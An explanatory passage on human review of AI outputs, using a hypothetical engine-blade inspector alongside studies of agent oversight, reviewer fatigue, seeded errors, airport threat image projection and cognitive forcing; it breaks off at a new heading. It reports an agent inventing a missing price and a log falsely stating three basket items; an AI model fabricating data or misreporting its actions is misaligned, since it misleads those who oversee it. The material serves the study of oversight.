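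*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with twelve participants each, of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and logs its steps. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had made up an estimate of the child's price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed. Another participant ordered food and read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket, when it contained two.

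In the second study, participants judged finished answers. Those who accepted a wrong one often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, though the tasks also differed. For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around such lists. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the answers when they missed an error. The samples were too small to be conclusive, but the results suggest that a good explanation can reassure reviewers without making them better informed.

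In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested whether people catch faults that nothing draws attention to. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a defect. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. When they missed it, they usually rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

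A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when they did one faultless task in between. That looks like complacency setting in after a single success, but the 11 cases came from just six people.

Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The groups were small (seven advanced programmers and six beginners), but the pattern fits Bainbridge's argument well. Programming skill seems to help people check an agent's code, but the agent now does the programming. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment already described their own coding as "getting rusty".

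The amount of material to review makes all of this worse. At 240 words a minute, the engine inspector could read about 115 words in 28.8 seconds, which would be only a small part of the log of an agent that had also searched a blade's maintenance history. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce plans, tool choices and reasoning faster than users can follow, and that users who must approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve.

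Anthropic has measured something close to this with Claude Code, its coding agent. It recruited 1,053 paid developers and did not tell them which behaviour it was testing, according to a caption quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The software site Hyrax reports that the developers stopped a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and that the rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic filter blocked the commands at a steady rate throughout, so the later ones were probably no harder to recognise.

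Fatigue would explain the decline, but the developers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have been careless from the start, because those who approve without reading get through prompts faster. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it used the comparison to justify making automatic review the default.

Figures from everyday use are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It takes this as a sign of habit, although most of those commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and Hyrax infers from this that developers read plans carefully but click through individual prompts. Some of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted something different.

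Many users stop reviewing individual steps. According to Anthropic's own data, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users automatically approve every Claude Code action in about 20% of sessions, and they give it more autonomy as they gain experience.

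## Measuring whether a reviewer catches errors

Anthropic could tell how many dangerous commands its paid developers let through because it knew which commands were dangerous. An engine base doesn't know which of the day's 1,000 readings are wrong, which is why it needs the inspector. To calculate how well the inspector catches errors, the base has to find out whether at least some of those readings are correct.

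### When review lowers the error rate

Let *p* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. The reviewer's *detection rate*, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that they catch and correct. The *false-override rate*, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change.

After the review, some errors remain because the reviewer missed them. They make up p(1 − d) of all outputs. Others exist because the reviewer changed something that was right, and these make up (1 − p)f. Together:

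error rate after review = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Without a reviewer, the error rate is p. If the reviewer corrects a fraction d of the errors and introduces errors into a fraction f of the correct outputs, review lowers the error rate by pd − (1 − p)f. Review therefore helps only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they add.

The table shows a day's work by a hypothetical inspector with two versions of the AI. The inspector catches 60% of the AI's wrong readings and wrongly changes 1% of the right ones.

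| Per 1,000 readings | AI wrong in 2% | AI wrong in 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI readings | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong readings the inspector corrects | 12 | 3 |
| Wrong readings that remain | 8 | 2 |
| Right readings the inspector spoils | 9.8 | 9.95 |
| Errors after review | about 18 | about 12 |
| Override rate | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| Share of overrides that are wrong | 45% | 77% |

The inspector reduces the first AI's errors from 20 to about 18, but increases the second AI's from 5 to about 12. The false-override rate (f) is only 1%, but it applies to nearly all the readings, while the detection rate (d) applies to only a handful. The inspector breaks even when the AI's error rate (p) equals f/(f + d), which is about 1.6% here, and adds errors when p is lower.

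### What each mistake costs

Counting all errors equally may be unfair to the inspector, since a missed crack does far more harm than a needless inspection. If a wrong output that gets through causes a loss of A, and a right output that the reviewer spoils causes a loss of B, review is worthwhile when pdA exceeds (1 − p)fB by at least the cost of the reviewer's time.

With the more accurate AI, the inspector prevents three errors and adds about ten, so review is worthwhile, leaving out wages, if A is more than about 3.3 times B. Suppose all five of the AI's errors are missed cracks, and each does 100 times as much harm as a needless inspection. Without review, the day's errors do 500 units of harm. With review, the number of errors rises from five to about twelve, but two missed cracks and about ten needless inspections do about 210 units of harm.

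That gain disappears if three of the ten wrong overrides dismiss real cracks that the AI had flagged, so the base should measure errors on cracked and uncracked blades separately.

An inspector can also raise *d* by objecting more often. Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, in which a person decides from uncertain evidence whether something is there. Airport baggage screening is a well-studied example. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) defines the *hit rate* as the share of bags with a prohibited item that the screener stops, and the *false alarm rate* as the share of harmless bags stopped. A screener who stops every bag has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 100%.

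Psychologists often combine the two rates into a single measure of skill called d′ (unrelated to the *d* above). They convert each rate into a distance on the normal curve and subtract one from the other. In theory, d′ stays the same when a person becomes readier to object but no more skilled. Sterchi and colleagues tested this with 31 professional screeners, who judged some bags in their usual way and others under an instruction to object more readily. Their d′ fell under the second instruction, although their skill had not changed. Another experiment with 124 screeners suggested that when false alarms increase, hits rise only about half as fast on the normal-curve scale as d′ assumes.

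If that also holds at the engine base, an inspector who objects more readily and wrongly changes 5% of right readings instead of 1% would catch about 72% of wrong readings instead of 60%. Calculating from d′ gives 82%. With the more accurate AI, and if missed cracks cost 100 times as much as needless inspections, the total cost would still fall slightly, from 210 units to about 188. But the inspector would now wrongly change 50 right readings a day, and the workshop might not have the staff to deal with them.

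### Why the override rate proves little

The override rate is easy to collect because the software can log every change. It equals pd + (1 − p)f, so the rate alone cannot determine the three unknowns. With the less accurate AI, the inspector overrides about 2.2% of readings, and about 45% of those overrides are wrong. An inspector who reversed 2.2% of readings at random would have the same override rate but leave about 41 errors instead of 18.

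A low override rate is just as ambiguous, because even a careful reviewer rarely overrides a very accurate system. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) suggests measuring, among other things, how many planted errors reviewers catch.

Overrides become more informative when someone checks whether they were right. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to log each override with the reviewer's reasons. If the engine base then examines the 22 disputed blades by hand, it will find that the inspector was right about 12 of them and wrong about 10. Ten wrong overrides among roughly 980 right readings gives an *f* of 1%. The base still can't work out *d*, because the eight errors the inspector missed are somewhere among the 978 readings they approved.

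### Checking the approvals

One way to find missed errors is to audit a random sample of approvals. Real errors are rare, so this takes a lot of work. With the less accurate AI, about 0.8% of approved readings are wrong, and an auditor who never makes a mistake would have to re-examine about 1,200 approvals to find ten missed errors. With the more accurate AI, it would take nearly 5,000. Auditors can save effort by sampling blurred images more heavily, as long as they correct for this when they estimate the overall rate.

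Breast cancer screening programs have long done such audits. European guidelines recommend regular review of screening mammograms, and *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* notes that up to half of later cancers can show signs on earlier images. Some of those signs looked harmless, and others were obvious but missed. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) cites estimates of missed cancers from 10% to 35%, depending on whether the person reviewing the earlier images knew about the later diagnosis.

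A *blind second reading* avoids that problem. A second inspector reads the image without seeing the AI's label or the first inspector's decision, so neither can anchor them. The base settles any disagreement by examining the blade. But a second reading takes as much work as the original inspection, and it doesn't count cracks that both readers miss.

### Seeded errors at the airport

A *seeded error* is a known wrong output that someone adds to a reviewer's normal work to test whether the reviewer catches it. Real errors are rare, but the organisation can choose how many seeded errors to add, and it knows the right answer to each.

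Airports have for years tested whether screeners catch threats by using *threat image projection*, which inserts recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images that screeners see at work. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to work on radar monitors and industrial inspectors that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which the UK kept in its law after leaving the EU, sets out how the system must work. The system may project a threat into the image of a real passenger's bag, or show a complete recorded image of a bag with a threat inside. The threat must not always appear in the same position, and screeners must get no hint of it beforehand. Afterwards, a message shows whether they caught or missed a projected threat, or stopped a bag that had none. Each screener logs in with a personal identifier,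 and the system must be able to keep individual results for at least 12 months. At many airports, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they can screen again.

The largest test of whether these scores predict how well screeners find real items is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). It covers 1,199,838 projected threats that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The system added a threat to 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Across 1,184 such tests at the X-ray machines, screeners found the item 79% of the time. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projected threats had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item.

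Screeners caught a larger share of projected threats than of real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean the screener would stop 90% of real bombs. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners or following the same people over time.

The airport data also lacked a counterpart to *f*. The system recorded only the total number of ordinary bags screeners rejected, and many of those contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. An engine base could measure *f* because it can examine every blade its inspector rejects.

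### How many seeded errors are enough

The number depends on the purpose of the test. To compare inspectors, the base needs scores with high *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between people rather than luck. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 adequate for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining.

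A standard formula predicted well how reliability grows with the number of tests. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). At this airport, a reliability of 0.7 took an average of 125 projected threats per screener, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. If the engine base seeded ten errors a day, it would reach 125 in 13 working days and 214 in 22. Its inspectors might differ from each other more or less than airport screeners do, which would change these numbers. At the airport, the number of threats needed rose over time. As average scores approached 90%, most screeners did well and the test could no longer distinguish between them. By the last six months, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 projected threats, more than any screener saw.

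The base can use ordinary sampling theory to estimate a single inspector's detection rate. If the true rate is 60%, the base needs about 92 seeded errors to estimate it to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence.

A reviewer who catches every seeded error can still have a substantial miss rate. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of catching all n seeded errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on m is the value that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) ≈ −m, so the bound is about 3/n.

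To claim with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses no more than 5% of errors, the base therefore needs the reviewer to catch 59 seeded errors without a miss, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. A bound of 1% requires 299. Drug regulators require the same rule for side effects that nobody suffered in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, a bound of 5% requires 90 seeded errors without a miss.

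A good reviewer would probably fail this test. Someone whose true miss rate is only 2% has about a 30% chance of catching all 59 errors. The base could allow one miss if it seeded 93 errors instead, but it should choose this rule before testing. If it keeps adding tests until the reviewer passes, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

### Are seeded errors realistic?

All of this assumes that reviewers treat seeded errors like real ones. Airport screeners have reported that they recognise some projected threats because they look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images from one airport and found 34% of them unrealistic. Some showed a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top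 of a small purse.

To measure how much this matters, the same researchers had 83 other screeners search the 600 images, mixed with harmless ones (*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025). Threats that lay at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, but the researchers estimate that without them the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Clutter mattered far more. When they left out the least cluttered images, the detection rate dropped by about ten percentage points, and a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag.

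The main danger is that seeded errors will be too easy to catch, even if they look genuine. An engine base could make one in seconds by labelling a picture of a large crack "sound". If the AI's real errors are mostly faint cracks in blurred images, the inspector will do much better on the test than at work. Errors that the AI actually made are better material, but the base can only use the ones somebody found. Cracks that the AI, the inspector and the auditors all missed will never get into the test, so the measured detection rate will probably still be somewhat too high.

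Another objection is that seeding changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. At airports, changing behaviour is partly the aim, because people miss more of what they rarely see. Evans and colleagues showed how strong this effect of rarity may be among experts. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They gave the cases fictitious names and kept them out of the official records. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file a final abnormal report, and none reported recognising one earlier. The planted cases raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, so cancer was still rare.

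The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the laboratory. The settings differed in other ways, so the rarity of cancer in the clinic may not explain the whole gap. Whatever the cause, an announced test with many errors to find would have made these radiologists look much better than they were in daily practice.

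This supports seeding errors sparingly and without notice when the purpose is measurement. If the base adds ten wrong readings a day to the five that its better AI produces, the inspector sees three times as many errors as before and may become more alert. The measured detection rate then applies to an inspector who works with seeded errors, and it may fall if the base stops adding them. That is a reason to keep seeding, though perhaps at a lower rate.

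Feedback can also mislead screeners. Buser and colleagues warn that when screeners are told a suspicious bag contains no projected threat, they may wrongly conclude that it contains no threat at all. The researchers recommend continuing covert tests, which also cover manual searches. At the engine base, the equivalent would be sending a blade with a known crack through the whole inspection, from the camera to the repair decision.

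### When two checks miss the same faults

If the inspector's detection rate turns out to be too low, the base may add a second check. How much this helps depends on whether both checks miss the same cracks. Suppose each misses a share q of them, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Both miss a crack with probability

q² + ρq(1 − q)

If two independent checks each miss 10% of cracks, 1% of cracks get past both. If the checks' misses instead have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 1% + 0.5 × 9%, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 cracked blades, 55 would get past both checks instead of 10.

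Failures are likely to be correlated whenever the checks have something in common. A blurred image can hide a crack from both inspectors, or both may see the AI's label before they examine the image. When one cause defeats several safeguards at once, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*.

When an AI and an inspector both check the same blade, they may miss the same cracks. If each misses 10% of all cracks and their misses correlate at 0.5, the inspector misses 55% of the cracks the AI missed. An inspector who finds 90% of cracks in a qualifying exam would then find only 45% of the ones they are there to catch. An exam made up of ordinary cracks can't measure this lower rate, however many cracks it includes.

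Correlation distorts blind second readings in a similar way. Suppose two inspectors each catch 60% of the AI's errors, and the base estimates the first inspector's detection rate from the errors the second one finds. If their misses are independent, the first will have caught 60% of those errors, and the estimate will be right. If their misses correlate at 0.5, the first will have caught 80% of them, and the base will greatly overestimate the inspector's detection rate. A physical crack test on a random sample of approved blades would give a more trustworthy figure, because it doesn't rely on the image that both inspectors read.

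## Designing the reviewer's task

If seeded errors show that the engine inspector catches too few cracks, changing the job is likely to help more than hiring someone else, because a new inspector would have the same screen and the same 28.8 seconds per image. The base decides what the inspector sees and in what order, how long each image gets, and what happens after an objection. There is experimental evidence on some of these choices and very little on others. One of the best-known remedies, making the reviewer judge first, did badly in a trial published in November 2026.

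### Evidence the AI did not write

A reviewer can't check the AI against its own account, so the engine inspector needs the full photograph. A crop the model selected is a poor substitute because it may leave out whatever the model missed. A second photograph from another angle and the picture from the blade's previous inspection would also help, though these add camera time in the workshop and viewing time at the screen.

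People may have evidence that an AI is wrong and still not use it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested in two experiments whether physicians override an AI's wrong classification of patients when they have the critical information themselves. The physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports better results from legal work. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who never answered the claim, and the reviewers had to check whether each case met a series of requirements. Without help, they did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. With it, they accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and they matched or outperformed the assistant alone on most requirements. This may be because each recommendation covered a single requirement, which gave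 reviewers something definite to check. An engine base could similarly ask for a separate finding on each region of the blade, though this would add several clicks per image.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*Cognitive forcing* means designing the task so that reviewers have to think before they can accept an AI's answer. The interface may hide the answer until the reviewer has given their own, or it may only delay it. This is meant to keep reviewers from anchoring on the AI's answer.

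The best-known support comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which analysed the answers of 199 online workers. They looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. It was right in 75% of cases, and in the rest it failed to identify the main source of carbohydrates. In some conditions, people saw the suggestion at once. In the forcing conditions, they either had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

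When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient to remove in 8% of cases, compared with 27% under forcing. People without any AI did so in 49% of cases, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other. The result therefore supports slowing people down in general more than it supports having them judge first.

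Forcing also did not improve accuracy overall. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases, accuracy on the other three quarters must have fallen from roughly 72% to 67%. The same trade-off would be harmful at the engine base if every error counted equally. With an AI that is wrong in 2% of readings, a gain of 19 percentage points on those readings would prevent far fewer errors than a loss of five points on the other 98% would add.

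*npj Digital Medicine* published the newer trial on 13 November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. According to Mark Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

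Even the first figure is below the 90% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so the physicians could classify a case correctly only by rejecting its answer. They did so more than half the time, but few recognised that the system had broken down. Six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that it had got worse, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

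Physicians who judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than those who saw the answer first. In the last block, they classified 52% of sounds correctly, compared with 65% for the other group. Neely notes that the study tested one skill in a laboratory, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice.

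Forcing people to judge first can only help if their own judgment is good, which may explain why it helped with meals and not with heart sounds. The meal's main source of carbohydrates was visible in the photograph, and nearly half of the unaided participants picked it from a list of about ten options. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, so a physician's first impression may also have been wrong, and harder to give up once they had committed to it.

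The AIs also behaved differently. The AI in the meal experiment made mistakes at a steady rate, while the physicians started with one that was usually right. Physicians who judged first would have repeatedly seen it agree with them, which may have taught them to trust it. This explanation is a guess, and some of the 13-point gap could be due to chance in a trial of 48 people.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

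In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors work through written cases with a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Doctors who consulted the AI from the start scored 85% on average, and those who first wrote down their own assessment scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources. But the AI alone did about as well as either group, so doctors could score well by mostly agreeing with it, and the trial is weak evidence about how well they catch its errors.

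The trial uncovered a problem that designers could easily miss. Doctors in the second group pasted their own assessment into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently first, but in 48% of sampled cases its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when it had not seen a doctor's assessment. Even when reviewers protect their own independence by judging first, sharing their assessment with the AI can influence its answer. A simple fix is to run the AI separately and hide its answer until the reviewer has committed to a judgment.

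### Reasons and confidence scores

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. They tested this in five experiments, in which a total of 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers in harder mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, but not in easy ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow or the payment for accuracy was higher.

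By this standard, a box around a suspected crack is a good explanation, because the inspector can check inside it in a second or two. No comparable explanation exists when the AI calls a blade sound, because the inspector has to search the whole image to confirm that there is no crack. That is the original task, and a paragraph about why the blade looks sound only adds reading. Explanations should therefore help the inspector dismiss false alarms but do little to help with missed cracks, which are the more dangerous errors.

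The EDPS recommends that systems show confidence scores to help people judge how reliable an output is. But in the meal experiment, people did not do significantly better when the interface also displayed the AI's confidence in doubtful cases. Scores may be more useful for deciding which images get the most time than for display beside the answer. Neither use helps when the model is confident and wrong. If it rates a cracked blade as 99% likely to be sound, an inspector guided by the score will spend less time on that blade.

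### Time, workload and the reviewer's role

Reviewers with too many cases may not choose sensibly which ones to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held design workshops with twelve people with grading experience, in two groups of computer scientists and two of psychologists. The participants first had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They later judged this approach inefficient, and some said the work made them feel useless or bored.

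On reflection, they preferred to check a subset, such as answers with full marks or none, or the answers of students just below the pass mark. One psychologist wanted to begin with the AI's least confident gradings, "where they need me most". Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for single answers when they designed their own interfaces on paper, because deciding on every answer would lead them back to marking. Another proposal was to separate finding errors from fixing them.

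Faas and colleagues turned these findings into twelve design considerations, including variety in the work, a clear role, feedback on results, contact with colleagues and a manageable load. They did not measure how many grading errors reviewers caught, so the considerations describe what reviewers want, which may differ from what makes them accurate. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

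The 2026 study of eight tutors tried similar features in real work. Each tutor reviewed at least five of the AI learning assistant's conversations a week, and in the ninth week Faas and colleagues introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing conversations
- a list for saving them
- comments on the tutors' feedback
- a page for sharing cases with other tutors
- messages to students
- a revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback

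The tutors most valued the filter and the sharing page, and all but one reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards. They still found the work repetitive and didn't know whether their corrections mattered. They also lacked a common standard. One tutor noticed judging something to be a problem in one conversation but not in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that somebody responsible for the system has to set the standard, which an interface can then display. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and this study did not count the errors they caught either.

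An engine base has an advantage because it can give its inspectors written limits for acceptable damage. It can also tell them, at little cost, what the workshop found on each disputed blade, which is feedback the tutors lacked. Giving inspectors more time per image is more expensive, because each inspector then reviews fewer images and the base has to hire more people or leave some images unread.

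### Stopping the work and taking over

The EDPS points out that reviewers may accept an output they doubt because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that later turns out to be right. Guilt can have the same effect. One workshop participant felt bad about lowering marks that the AI had set too high, because the students would otherwise have kept them. An engine inspector who grounds an aircraft over a scratch causes a delay that everyone notices, while a missed crack may not be discovered for months.

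Inspectors therefore need authority to stop work without penalty, even when a stop proves unnecessary. Managers can judge each stop by what the inspector could see at the time, and keep the number of stops out of performance reviews. The evidence for this is mostly indirect and comes from places where such authority was missing, such as the Polish employment offices whose managers discouraged overrides. This approach will cause more needless delays and make it harder for managers to correct an overcautious inspector.

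A handover needs something to trigger it. The EDPS warns that a system can register high uncertainty and carry on unless its designers have built in a way to stop or call for help. Even that isn't enough if the system doesn't detect the problem. In 2016, a Tesla driver died when Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky. A handover rule based on the car's own uncertainty might not have helped.

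Some triggers should therefore come from outside the model. A simple program that measures sharpness can send a blurred photograph to the inspector however confident the AI is. The inspector also has more time than a driver, because a blade can wait on a shelf until someone has studied it. But blades will pile up at the base whenever the camera is out of focus.

### Practice without the AI

Someone who takes over from the AI needs the skill to do the work alone, and as Bainbridge argued, monitoring doesn't maintain it. One remedy is to have inspectors read some images without the AI's help. If the AI is better than the inspector on average, this will let more cracks through unless the base compares the two answers before releasing the blade. With that comparison, the inspector is simply judging the image before seeing the AI's answer. The need for practice is therefore a reason to have reviewers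 judge first at least some of the time, even if it doesn't improve their accuracy on the day. Seeded errors can show whether they are getting enough practice.

### The engine inspector's new job

The base could apply all this by giving its inspector 200 images a day instead of 1,000. Suppose 120 get full review because the AI marked a crack or had low confidence, the photograph is blurred, or the AI wasn't tested on that engine type. The other 80 are a random sample of the remaining 880. The base also mixes in ten seeded errors, and doesn't tell the inspector why any image is on the list. At 100 seconds each, the 210 images take five hours and 50 minutes. After a half-hour lunch, that leaves 100 minutes for short breaks every half-hour and for talking to the workshop.

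The largest drawback is that the AI's readings of the other 800 images take effect without anyone looking at them. The records should show that those blades no longer get human review. A regulator may refuse to allow this arrangement. Reading all 1,000 images at the new pace would take five inspectors.

Whether the new arrangement catches more of the cracks that the AI misses depends on how well the base selects images for full review. Suppose the hurried inspector caught 60% of those cracks and the unhurried one catches 80% of those in the images they read. If a share s of the missed cracks falls in the full-review group, the inspector also sees one in 11 of the rest through the random sample, and the share caught is:

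0.8 × [s + (1 − s)/11]

The inspector catches more of the missed cracks than the 60% caught under the old job only if s, the share that the selection rules pick out, is above about 73%. If the rules pick out 90% of the missed cracks, the inspector catches 73% of them all. If the rules pick out only half, the inspector catches 44%, which is worse than under the old job. The base should therefore test the rules on past AI errors before it changes the job. The random sample would take too long to reveal a bad rule. If one missed crack a day falls among the 880 images, the inspector would need about 137 working days to find ten of them.

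For each image, the inspector first sees the photograph, a second angle and the picture from the last inspection, without the AI's marks. They enter "sound", "crack" or "unsure" for each region of the blade, and only then see the AI's reading. If the two disagree, or the inspector is unsure, the workshop tests the blade physically, so the inspector can't wrongly dismiss a crack that the AI found. A false alarm by either leads to one needless test.

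Given the heart-sound result, the base should also check whether its own inspectors do better when they judge first. It could show the AI's reading first on a random half of the images and compare how many seeded errors the inspectors catch in each half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between the two groups of physicians, it would need about 220 seeded errors in each half. At ten seeded errors a day, the test would take 44 working days.

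The inspector can halt a batch at any time, but the heart-sound trial suggests that people may not notice a failing AI, so some halts should be automatic. One trigger is the inspector finding a crack in the random sample that the AI missed. The base then holds every blade that the AI passed that day without human review until someone has read the images, which takes nearly four inspector-days for 800 blades.

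The base could also halt work when disagreements jump. If the inspector and the AI normally disagree on ten of the 200 images, the limit could be 20. Chance alone would cause such a halt less than once a year, provided that disagreements on different images are independent. If the AI got worse and disagreements doubled, the rule would halt work on about half of all days, so the base would probably learn of the problem within two or three shifts. A lower limit would give faster warning but more false halts. Because no such limit can detect a fault that both the AI and the inspector miss, the base also has to keep physically testing some approved blades.

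## The dispute over keeping a human reviewer

At 100 seconds per image, the engine base would need five inspectors to review every image its AI processes in a day. It is unclear what the AI would add if the base had that many inspectors, or why the base would need them if the AI also finds cracks better than they do. Critics have turned both doubts into general arguments against relying on human review. They also argue that rules requiring a reviewer make bad systems easier to adopt.

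### Does checking mean redoing the work?

British police forces are under pressure to save time with general-purpose AI, meaning systems built on large language models that will attempt almost any task someone can describe in words. They might use it to summarise witness statements or sort incoming reports, with an officer checking the results. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, call this plan incoherent. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

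1. The AI produces the whole analysis that a human analyst would otherwise have written.
2. To find an error in it, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently.
3. A reviewer who already knows it doesn't need the AI, and one who works it out has redone the job.
4. A police force can therefore save labour only to the extent that it relaxes oversight.

Relins and Birks exempt narrow tools, such as a program that produces a risk score. They say the person does a different job from the machine, by judging whether the score makes sense given information the tool lacks. But the engine AI is a narrow tool, and an inspector verifying its reading of "sound" still has to search the whole image. A general-purpose system can produce claims that are easier to verify. If it reports that a witness gave a car's registration on page 4, an officer can check that page.

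The work of checking an output seems to depend more on what the output claims. Confirming that something is present often takes much less work than confirming that it is absent. Someone told that 8,633 equals 89 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. If they are told that 8,641 has no factors other than 1 and itself, the obvious method is to try dividing it by all 24 prime numbers up to 89, which is as much work as they would have done without being told. Many safety tasks show a similar difference between confirming presence and confirming absence.

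| AI output | Cheap to check | About as costly as the original work |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of a blade image | Whether there is a crack at the marked spot | Whether there is a crack anywhere else |
| Inspection schedule | Whether any interval exceeds the permitted limit | Whether the corrosion estimates behind it are right |
| Summary of a maintenance log | Whether an entry it cites is in the log | Whether it leaves out an entry that matters |
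| Control software | Whether it passes its tests | Whether it does something dangerous that no test covers |

So a reviewer can find some errors without redoing the work, but the omissions in the last column are often more dangerous. Easy checks can also make people overconfident. Relins and Birks cite research in which programs written by language models passed automatic tests but were often still unfit for use.

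Repetition can be the purpose in safety-critical operations, but the third step depends on the assumption that repeated work is wasted. A second reading of a blade's images saves no time, but it may find a crack that the first reading missed. Likewise, an AI that finds cracks the inspectors miss is useful even if they still read every image.

The conclusion is right that labour and oversight trade off against each other, but the loss of oversight can be small relative to the labour saved. If the selection rules for the redesigned job pick out 90% of the cracks that the AI misses, one inspector catches 73% of all the cracks it misses, compared with 80% if five inspectors read everything. The base saves four-fifths of the labour, and the share of these cracks caught falls by seven percentage points. With poor selection rules, the loss is much larger.

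A good trade-off therefore requires knowing in advance where the AI tends to fail. Relins and Birks argue that nobody knows this about general-purpose AI in policing. They want police forces to pause operational use until suitable tests and findings exist, and to prefer narrow tools where these can do the job. Their argument largely succeeds for work where omissions matter and nobody can predict them.

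### Green's case against oversight policies

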